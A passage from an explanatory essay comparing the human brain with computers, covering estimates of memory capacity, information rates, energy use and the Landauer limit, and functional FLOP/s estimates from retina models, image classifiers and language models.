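A program could store the wiring in less space. The order of the names on a neuron's list doesn't matter, and leaving it out reduces the space needed to about 25 to 28 bits per synapse. Most connections are also local, so most of the names could be short. But the wiring would probably still take more space than the synapse strengths.

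The brain may also store memories in its wiring, by growing new synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* gives separate limits for storage in weights and in wiring. Choosing one of N possible weights stores at most log2 N bits, and choosing one of n possible targets for a new synapse stores at most log2 n. If a growing synapse has 1,000 targets within reach, the choice of target stores at most about 10 bits, about twice as much as a choice among Bartol's 26 synaptic strengths. These limits assume an observer who can inspect every synapse. The brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes, and may recover much less that way.

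### What people actually remember

In a 1986 paper, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, after whom the physical limit on computing energy is named) estimated memory capacity from people's performance on memory tests rather than from their synapses. He used experiments in which people studied text, pictures or other material and later took tests on it, and calculated how many bits they must have retained to do as well as they did. They retained around two bits per second of study, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, with an allowance for forgetting, this comes to about 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

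Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at a looser limit. They estimate that people take in at most about 10 bits of usable information per second. At that rate, a person learning day and night for 100 years would acquire 3e10 bits, just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the pace of a champion card memoriser, but their own table lists the champion at 17.7 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. They then add 0.8 gigabytes for inherited information, counting the whole genome at two bits for each of its 3 billion bases, for a total of about 5 gigabytes.

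By comparison, the language model Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in 2025, has 1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1 terabyte.

| What is stored | Size |
|---|---|
| Names of the neurons that synapses connect to | 460 to 4,600 terabytes |
| Strengths of synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 60 to 600 terabytes |
| Kimi K2's parameters | 1 terabyte |
| Zheng and Meister's limit on inherited and learned information | 5 gigabytes |
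| Landauer's estimate of what a person retains | 125 megabytes |

Kimi K2 has 8,000 times the storage that Landauer's estimate implies a person needs, but at most a sixtieth of what the brain's synapses could hold. Its developers trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its size is weak evidence of how much storage human knowledge needs.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

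The brain has at least 100,000 synapses for every bit in Landauer's estimate. This may be partly because the brain stores information inefficiently. Zheng and Meister point out that it has ample capacity for wasteful learning rules or massive redundancy. They doubt that it keeps spare copies of whole neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can cause blindness in part of the visual field. But the brain could spread one memory over many unreliable synapses without duplicating neurons.

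Much of the brain's wiring also serves purposes other than memory, and a lot of it repeats. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type appears all over the visual field with similar connections. Image-recognition programs often apply the same computation across an image too, but they need to store only one set of weights for every position, while the brain has to build the circuit again at each one. Counting synapses therefore overestimates how much a computer would have to store.

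Memory tests, by contrast, underestimate how much people store, because they miss skills that people can't recite, such as riding a bicycle. Zheng and Meister's limit would cover skills too, if everything people learn enters at 10 bits per second or less. They defend this assumption with an experiment on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the kittens had learned the new range perfectly, they would have acquired only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

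Those 2 bits describe the change in the kittens' surroundings, not how many synapses had to change in response. The 5-gigabyte limit has the same weakness as a guide to hardware, because a short description can produce something much larger. Izhikevich's program, for example, was tiny compared with the 1e15 random connections it generated. A working system may need memory for the result as well as the description.

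Some biologists doubt that synapses store long-term memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, collects the evidence against synaptic storage, much of it from a review by Samuel Gershman. Most dendritic spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, though memories can last much longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant synapses break apart during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that the machinery that reads genes in the cell nucleus stores memories instead. He concedes that this kind of storage poses a problem, because information would have to get from the synapses into the nucleus, and come back out as spikes within the second or so it takes to remember something. If he is right, the terabyte figures based on synapses don't measure the brain's capacity for long-term memory.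 Landauer's estimate would still stand, because it doesn't depend on where the brain stores memories.

### Moving information around the brain

Many programs spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic, so some people have compared brains with computers by how much information they move. AI Impacts used a unit called traversed edges per second, or TEPS, from a supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark program stores a huge network of points joined by lines, called edges. It starts at one point, follows the edges outwards, and is scored by how many it follows per second. It does almost no arithmetic and spends most of its time looking up where each edge leads, often fetching that information from a distant part of the machine.

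If neurons are the points of a graph and synapses are its edges, a spike traverses one edge each time it arrives at a synapse. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got about 2e13 to 6e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Like Carlsmith's estimate, this counts synaptic events, and it falls within his range of 1e13 to 1e15. AI Impacts then compared supercomputers with known TEPS and FLOP/s scores and found that they performed about 500 FLOP/s for each TEPS. A typical supercomputer with the brain's TEPS would therefore perform 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

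Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU. The GPU did well enough to suggest that 1e14 FLOP/s or less would match the brain, which is at least a hundred times below AI Impacts' range. Carlsmith discusses estimates based on communication only briefly and warns that he hasn't vetted them.

One reason for such a gap is that a single spike reaches thousands of synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1e11 neurons send 1e10 to 1e11 spikes per second. If a program sent each spike as a 37-bit number identifying the neuron that fired, the traffic would be 46 to 460 gigabytes per second. A V100 can read about 900 gigabytes per second from its memory, so by this count one chip is enough. But if the program must also fetch 8 bytes for every synapse that a spike reaches, the traffic rises to between 80,000 and 8 million gigabytes per second, which would take roughly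 90 to 9,000 V100s. The brain avoids this extra traffic because, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith, it keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its computing.

The factor of 500 widens the gap further. It arises because supercomputers have much arithmetic capacity that sits idle during a network search, so it doesn't show that each synaptic event needs 500 FLOPs. With Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, the same TEPS would need 2e13 to 6e16 FLOP/s. The benchmark's network is also harder to handle than a brain, because its edges connect nodes stored all over the machine, whereas a program simulating a brain could keep neighbouring neurons close together in memory.

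AI Impacts' figure may be a fair guide to how large an ordinary supercomputer must be to handle the brain's communication, but it is a poor guide to how much arithmetic the brain's work requires. Comparing the brain with one V100 is also no guide to storage, because the chip holds at most 32 gigabytes. Storing the synaptic strengths would take about 1,900 V100s even at the low estimate.

### Ten bits per second

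Zheng and Meister's storage limit uses their estimate that human behavior, whatever the task, has an information rate of 10 bits per second. They calculate this rate from the number of different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, they count which keys are pressed but not how hard. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second.

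Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate, because memorising, which requires no finger movement, is about as slow. In one contest, a player looks at a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. The figure of 10 is approximate, and the rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits per second that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit.

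Critics mainly object that the rate excludes unconscious signals, such as those people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including them would make the rate vastly higher, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

A robot that has to keep its balance needs a faster connection to its body than 10 bits per second, but a machine that only answers questions may need no more than that to keep up with a person. Neither rate measures how much computation happens between input and output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice takes a moment or an hour.

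Zheng and Meister divide the brain into an "outer" brain, which handles the large volume of signals from the senses and to the muscles, and an "inner" brain, which works on the few bits that control behaviour. They see good reasons for the outer brain to have so many neurons, and don't claim that a whole brain needs little hardware. But they have found no convincing explanation for the number of neurons in the inner brain. If there is none, a program could do the inner brain's work with far less hardware than its synapse count suggests.

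## The brain's energy use and the physical limits on computation

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, so the brain's 20 watts limit how much it can erase each second. This gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power that doesn't depend on how many synapses there are or what they do.

### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses 20% of the body's energy, or nearly 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Its cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it splits.

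Much of this energy only keeps the tissue ready to work. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) cites a breakdown from Lennie's 2003 study in which holding neurons at their resting voltage uses 28% of the energy, doing the same for glia uses 10%, and spikes use 13%. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that about 40% of the brain's energy goes to jobs other than signalling, such as making proteins and fats.

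Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy differently. They counted the energy used for spikes and other parts of sending a signal between neurons as communication, and the energy a neuron uses to process its inputs before firing as computation. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The total is much less than the brain's 20 watts because it covers only the cortex, and because cells lose a lot of the energy in glucose as heat while making ATP.

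To test their definition, Levy and Calvert calculated how many successful inputs a neuron should need before it fires, if evolution had maximised the bits it computes per joule. They got about 2,000, close to the 2,500 they had found by another method. This gives the definition some support, but the ratio of 35 between communication and computation is uncertain, because a year earlier, in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they had estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts and communication just over 20 times as much.

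Chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. A box with a single gas molecule in it shows why. Say the box stores a 0 when the molecule is in the left half and a 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, you have to leave the molecule in the left half wherever it started, for example by slowly pushing in a piston from the right until the volume has halved. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules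 per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives:

*Energy per erased bit = kT ln 2*

The molecule ends up no hotter than before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. No other mechanism can erase the bit with less heat, because erasing turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which requires at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T.

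The brain runs at about 310 kelvin. It has to release its heat into the blood and skull, so cold weather doesn't lower the limit. At that temperature:

*1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3e-21 joules per bit*

Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, enough to erase about 7e21 bits per second.

Sandberg got 1.6e22 from the same 20 watts because he put the limit at 1.3e-21 joules. He evidently used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). Correcting this divides his answer by 2.3 and makes it agree with Carlsmith's.

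The correction strengthens one of Sandberg's points. He asked whether a brain's power could run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, for each of 8e14 synapses. By his figures, there would be enough energy to erase about 17 bits per FLOP. With the right logarithm, there is only enough to erase 7, so a machine that erased 8 bits per FLOP couldn't run the models on 20 watts at body temperature, even if it wasted no other energy.

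### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one. If each number has 8 bits, each FLOP erases at least 8 bits, so 7e21 bit erasures per second allow about 1e21 FLOP/s.

Real circuits also erase intermediate results. The most efficient multiplier design in a 2011 comparison that Carlsmith cites erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits when n is 8. That lowers the ceiling to about 1e19 FLOP/s. Existing chips erase even more, roughly one bit every time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit digital multiplier has about 3,000 transistors. If each transistor switched once per multiplication, the ceiling would be about 2e18 FLOP/s.

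All three figures are above 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's main range. They apply to an ideal machine with the same power supply as a brain, and using them to limit what the brain itself does requires two more assumptions.

One is that computing requires erasing information, which in principle it doesn't. If a program adds 5 and 3 and keeps the 5 next to the 8, it can always recover the 3. A longer calculation can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear its workspace. This method, called reversible computing, needs only moderately more time and memory. Even a calculation as long as finding the prime factors of RSA-240 need not erase a single bit, because the number and its prime factors determine each other.

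The other assumption is that the brain's operations resemble FLOPs. Some process in the brain might erase one bit but take a thousand FLOPs to imitate. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, you can work out how many bricks are enough from the amount of mortar in the old bridge only if the old bridge is made of brick.

### Why most experts treat it as a ceiling anyway

Most of the experts Carlsmith describes thought that the brain's work needs fewer FLOPs than the number of bits the brain could erase, probably by several orders of magnitude. One reason is that perception seems to consist largely of discarding information. When a rock flies at your head, trillions of photons reach your eyes, but you need to know little more than whether to dodge left or right. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation.

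The stronger argument is that neurons are nothing like reversible hardware. Reversible computers need extremely precise parts that waste almost no energy, which makes them very hard to build. The brain is warm and noisy, and it moves chemicals by diffusion, which can't be reversed without spending energy. A typical spike in the cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 kT to send what may be a single bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, points out that the nerve signal to kick your leg also uses far more energy than the limit requires, and he thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes close to that limit.

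Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, was more open-minded and told Carlsmith that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computation. But he still thought it reasonable to use Landauer's principle for an upper bound, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020).

The ceiling on the brain's computation is much lower if we use the energy of real biological events instead of the theoretical minimum. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer limit, so 20 watts can power at most about 2e20 of these events per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would cap the requirement at 2e19 FLOP/s. In 1989 Ralph Merkle based his estimate on a larger event, a spike jumping from one gap in an axon's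 insulation to the next. Each jump takes about 5e-15 joules, so 10 watts would power 2e15 jumps per second, which Merkle thought was also about the number of synaptic operations per second.

The Landauer figure is almost certainly far too high as an estimate. David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, expects it to be a substantial overestimate (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Kaplan, in notes also published by Open Philanthropy, compares it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

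The Landauer limit is still useful against very large estimates. Markram's 4e29 FLOP/s for a molecular simulation is more than 10 million times the number of bits the brain can erase per second. A simulation at that level would spend nearly all its operations on detail that the brain can't be using as separate, irreversible steps of computation. Carlsmith concludes that a requirement above 7e21 FLOP/s is very unlikely. He admits that he relies mostly on the arguments about hardware, and that the energy of one erased bit has no special significance without Landauer's principle.

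### Is the brain close to the best that physics allows?

Around 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, a writer on the web forum LessWrong, disagreed, arguing in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is highly efficient in its use of energy and in several other respects, such as its use of space. He thinks this matters for AI forecasts because, if the brain is near the practical limit, machines that match it would have little room to improve rapidly through better hardware.

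Cannell argues that the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is the wrong measure for a working computer. Random thermal motion can flip a bit protected by only a small energy barrier. With a barrier of 35 kT, the chance of a flip on each attempt is about e^−35, or roughly one in 1e15. That is low enough for a reliable machine, but 35 kT is 50 times the Landauer limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the main reply, disputes the factor of 50. The barrier has to be high, but a device could in principle raise and lower it slowly and recover most of the energy. Ordinary chips don't do this, so the factor is realistic for them, though physics doesn't require it. In a comment on the reply, Cannell defends the factor by citing several papers, beginning with Landauer's own.

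He also argues that a synapse does more than flip a switch, because it adds a graded amount to the neuron's voltage. If that amount depends on the number of ions that flow, and the number varies randomly by about its square root, a signal accurate to one part in 32 takes around 1,000 ions. If each ion takes as much energy as a reliable bit, the synapse needs 50,000 times the Landauer limit. However, a digital circuit can record a number from 1 to 32 with five switches, so the energy for 1,000 ions is necessary only if the computer has to represent numbers the way a synapse does.

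Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who estimates that one synaptic transmission actually uses about 1e-14 joules. That is 3 million times the Landauer limit, roughly in line with Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. On the generous figures above, reliability and graded signals explain all but a factor of about 70. Cannell would attribute much of the rest to wiring, and Levy and Calvert's results support his view that wiring is important.

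The brain does not operate near the physical limit on energy efficiency. At that limit it would erase 7e21 bits per second, and with 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, each event would have to erase at least 7 million bits. The synapses Bartol studied store fewer than five bits each. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron uses 1e8 times the ideal minimum energy to compute.

Cannell's narrower claim, about conventional computers that work at ordinary temperatures and send signals along wires, is harder to dismiss. Critics have suggested getting around it with optical or superconducting links, or with smaller parts and active cooling. How much these would help is an engineering question, and the dispute has had little expert attention. One LessWrong user who admired Cannell's analysis but couldn't judge it posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*.

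Ma and Guo go much further than Cannell and estimate that the brain's power is only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. They assume 128 erased bits per FLOP and 6.24e18 FLOP/s, which they derived from the Planck time. With Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, the same formula gives about 8,000 times the limit.

### How much power a machine would need

At its full 300 watts, a V100 uses about 3e-12 joules per FLOP. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy for one switch in a modern computer at about 1e-17 joules, so a single FLOP on a V100 uses as much energy as about 300,000 switches. Newer chips use less energy per FLOP. Nvidia rates its H100, from 2022, at about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on up to 700 watts, or about 7e-13 joules per FLOP. The table shows the power each chip would draw at full speed, excluding cooling and the rest of the computer.

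| Computing power needed | Power with V100s | Power with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 30 watts | 7 watts |
| 1e15 FLOP/s, his central figure | 3 kilowatts | 700 watts |
| 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of his range | 300 kilowatts | 70 kilowatts |
| 1e21 FLOP/s, the 8-bit Landauer ceiling | 3 gigawatts | 700 megawatts |

This table supports the common claim that the brain is far more efficient than a computer only if the brain does a lot of computing. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain is 35 times as efficient as an H100, but if 3e13 FLOP/s is enough to match it, the two are about equally efficient. Sandberg warns that if you assume a number of operations and then calculate the energy, you can get "any answer you want". His example is the physicist Lawrence Krauss's 2015 claim that a computer to match the human mind would need over 10 terawatts, within a factor of two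 of all the power humanity used. Sandberg calculated that this implied about 4e20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates. H100s could do that many operations per second on about 280 megawatts.

The brain's energy advantage is much clearer if the machine has to copy what synapses do. At 1.3 nanojoules per memory fetch, fetching the data for 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second would take between 13 kilowatts and 1.3 megawatts, not counting the energy for arithmetic. Detailed simulations use even more power per neuron. *Information Thermodynamics* gives about 400 kilowatts for the supercomputer behind the Blue Brain Project, whose models had far fewer neurons than a human brain.

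Neuromorphic chips reduce the energy needed to fetch data from memory by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it, as the brain does. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses. Its designers measured about 26 picojoules per synaptic event, which is a fiftieth of what an ordinary chip uses for the memory fetch alone but 2,600 times Meier's figure for a real synapse. Larger neuromorphic machines exist, such as Intel's Hala Point with 1.15 billion neurons, but we can't tell from a manufacturer's maximum power rating how much energy they would use on work that people do.

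### Energy per finished task

Watts measure how fast something uses energy, so a machine that draws more power than a brain can still use less energy on a task if it finishes sooner. Sandberg's example is adding a thousand numbers, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A chip drawing 300 watts for three microseconds uses about a thousandth of a joule.

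The best-documented energy figure for the kind of work people give to chatbots comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt for the Gemini assistant in May 2025. That is 864 joules, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of it, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06. Idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling used the rest. If you count only the AI chips, in Google's most efficient data centres, the figure falls to 0.10 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 18 seconds.

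The company measured its own product, and the median it reported doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Elsworth's team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, some of them very long, use a disproportionate amount of energy. But two outside figures are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours but didn't explain the method, and the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3.

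Software can change these numbers quickly. Google's energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models. A year earlier, a median prompt would have used about 8 watt-hours, as much as the brain uses in 24 minutes. A comparison between the brain and an AI system's energy per answer therefore depends mostly on which product is measured and when.

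The comparison also depends on what you include. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency figures are comparable only if they state where the system begins and ends. Google's figure covers cooling and idle machines but leaves out training and the user's device. The human equivalent of cooling and idle machines is the rest of the body, which uses four times as much energy as the brain. If a person takes ten minutes to write an answer, the brain uses 3.3 watt-hours and the whole body about 17. A median Gemini prompt that did the same job would use 14 times less energy than the brain and 70 times less than the whole body.

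An AI agent working on a long software project may call its model hundreds or thousands of times, often with far more text than a typical chatbot prompt. Even if each call used only 0.24 watt-hours, a thousand calls would use 240 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 12 hours. Whether the agent is more energy-efficient than a programmer then depends on whether it does more than 12 hours of the programmer's work, and whether anyone has to redo the job.

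## The computation used by artificial systems that do the same tasks

If a machine already does the job of some part of the brain, we can measure the computing power it uses and scale up, without having to know how the neurons work:

*FLOP/s for the whole brain = FLOP/s of the machine ÷ the part's share of the brain*

Carlsmith calls this the functional method. The artificial system may do only some of what the brain tissue does, which would make the estimate too low. The tissue's share of the brain is also often a guess, and any error in that share throws the estimate off by the same factor.

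### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin layer of tissue in the eye. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed several layers of neurons, and the axons of about a million ganglion cells carry the results out of the eye through the optic nerve. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other circuit in the nervous system.

In 1988 Hans Moravec compared it with robot vision, which he worked on. He assumed that the retina does two things, detecting edges and detecting motion. In his experience, a program needed about 100 calculations to do either for one small patch of an image. He gave each ganglion cell one patch and updated it ten times per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images:

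*1e6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 updates per second = 1e9 calculations per second*

By Moravec's figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's scaling factor assumes that the retina weighs 0.02 grams. Rahul Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which would lower the result to about 4e12. Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain are built too differently, and he preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec replied that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He also thought that the retina had probably evolved to do more computing than the same amount of average brain tissue, because vision matters so much. If so, his method overestimates the whole brain's computation.

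The figure of 1e9 for the retina itself is probably too low. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day. Moravec also knew that people can see a light flicker at up to 50 flashes per second, five times the update rate he used.

### Networks that predict retinal cells

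More recent estimates come from artificial networks that predict when ganglion cells fire. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on recordings from salamander retinas responding to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at more than 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.8 that the cells' variability allows.

The network uses about 2e10 FLOPs to predict one second of activity. Nearly all of this goes on processing the image, and many cells can share that work, so the computation per cell depends on how many cells you assume share it. A typical experiment has about ten cells, which would mean 2e9 FLOP/s per cell and 2e15 FLOP/s for the retina's million ganglion cells. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the input, and got 1e13 FLOP/s for the retina. The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, and he says he has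 no clear way to choose the number of cells.

A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the firing of primate ganglion cells. It uses about 1e5 FLOPs for each 0.83-millisecond step, or about 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith similarly assumed that every ganglion cell needs its own copy of this network, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. This is probably too high, because Batty's team designed the network to be shared between cells.

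The table scales all three retina estimates up to the whole brain.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec (1e9) | Salamander network (1e13) | Primate network (1e14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
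| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The two networks imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain, mostly above the 1e13 to 1e17 that Carlsmith estimates from synapses. He treats these estimates as weak evidence that his range is too low. The networks are early attempts, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. The first network trained to copy a cortical neuron turned out to be over a thousand times larger than necessary, and the same could be true of these two. An image classifier can recognise the objects in a picture with about half the computation of the salamander network, while taking in about 60 times as many input values.

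The estimates could also be too low. Both networks handle only a limited range of small black-and-white images, and neither adapts to changing light. The retina also seems to learn less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections, so it may not be typical of brain tissue.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex receives the retina's signals and does much of the processing needed to recognise things. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, includes the right label in its top five guesses about 95% of the time. At least one human tester has scored almost exactly the same. The program uses 1e9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so the program would need 1e10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

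To scale this up, Carlsmith had to estimate what share of the brain's capacity goes into classifying images, and how much more computation the program would need to truly match human performance. He calls both estimates "very made-up".

| Estimate | Share of the brain's capacity | Extra computation to reach human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
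| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The low estimate assumes that classifying images uses 10% of the visual cortex, the middle estimate 1%, and the high estimate 1% of V1, the area that handles the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. The sizes of these areas are also uncertain. Carlsmith estimates that V1 contains 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and the whole visual cortex 1% to 10%.

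The extra computation is even harder to estimate. A factor of 10 would roughly cover the difference between the program's 150,000 input values and the optic nerve's million fibres. The factor of 100 comes from a larger program that performs better on ObjectNet, a set of realistic photographs on which the accuracy of earlier programs fell by 40% to 45%. Carlsmith says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

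Some evidence supports comparing these programs with the visual cortex. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that a network trained only to label pictures could explain 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons. A network trained on the neural recordings themselves did no better. But V1 also does other things. In about half of the 307 neurons recorded in the study, the picture accounted for less than 15% of the variation in firing. Activity in a mouse's V1 also depends on how the mouse is moving and on its estimate of where it is in a maze.

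Choosing a different vision task would also change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in one picture, uses 3e11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from EfficientDet-D7, with the same guesses about everything else, would give an estimate of 3e15 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain.

It isn't clear that the share has a true value. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Still, he points out that an estimate much above 1e17 FLOP/s requires assuming that a model of just 1% of V1 would need about a thousand times as much computation as the classifier. He takes this as weak evidence that the top of his range isn't far too low.

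### Speech, translation and Drexler's comparison

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler applied the method to AI products already in use. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe speech about as accurately as a person, using 1e9 FLOP/s. Drexler guessed that this task takes more than 0.1% of the brain's activity, which implies less than 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needed 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He guessed that translation takes 1% of the brain's activity, which implies 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. From these two systems and an image-recognition program, he concluded that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's computing capacity.

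Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in 2005, from a program that works out where sounds come from. The program used 1e11 calculations per second, and he assumed it did the work of 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Carlsmith lists these estimates but did not check them. They are low partly because the programs do much less than people doing the same tasks. A human translator can also explain a sentence, notice that it makes no sense or ask the writer what it means, and some of the brain activity that Drexler assigned to translation presumably supports those abilities.

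### How much computation a language model uses

Today's language models do a much wider range of tasks, including translating, programming and proving theorems. We can therefore compare a machine with a person on whole tasks, without guessing which part of the brain the machine corresponds to.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most of the work consists of combining incoming numbers with the model's parameters, the stored numbers that training has set. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the program adds the result to a running total. That is two FLOPs, which gives a simple rule:

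*FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × active parameters*

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to produce a given token. Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the computer still has to store all the parameters.

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. At 50 tokens per second, it uses:

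*2 × 49e9 × 50 = 4.9e12 FLOP/s*

This is about 200 times less than Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, and half the low end of his range. That amount of computation also generates text much faster than a person writes. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so matching an expert typist at 120 words per minute would take under three tokens per second, or about 2.6e11 FLOP/s.

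OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, but we can use the rule to work out how large a model would have to be to use 1e15 FLOP/s. At 50 tokens per second, it would need 10 trillion active parameters, about 200 times as many as Mistral Large 4. Energy use offers another rough check. In May 2025, the AI chips running Google's Gemini assistant used 0.14 watt-hours on a median prompt. An Nvidia H100 could perform about 7e14 FLOPs with that energy, which would take a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s less than a second.

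### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only arithmetic that involves parameters. A language model also compares each new token with the earlier ones in its context, the text it is working on, and combines information from them. This step is called attention. In a standard design, it takes about:

*FLOPs per token = 4 × tokens in the context × width × layers*

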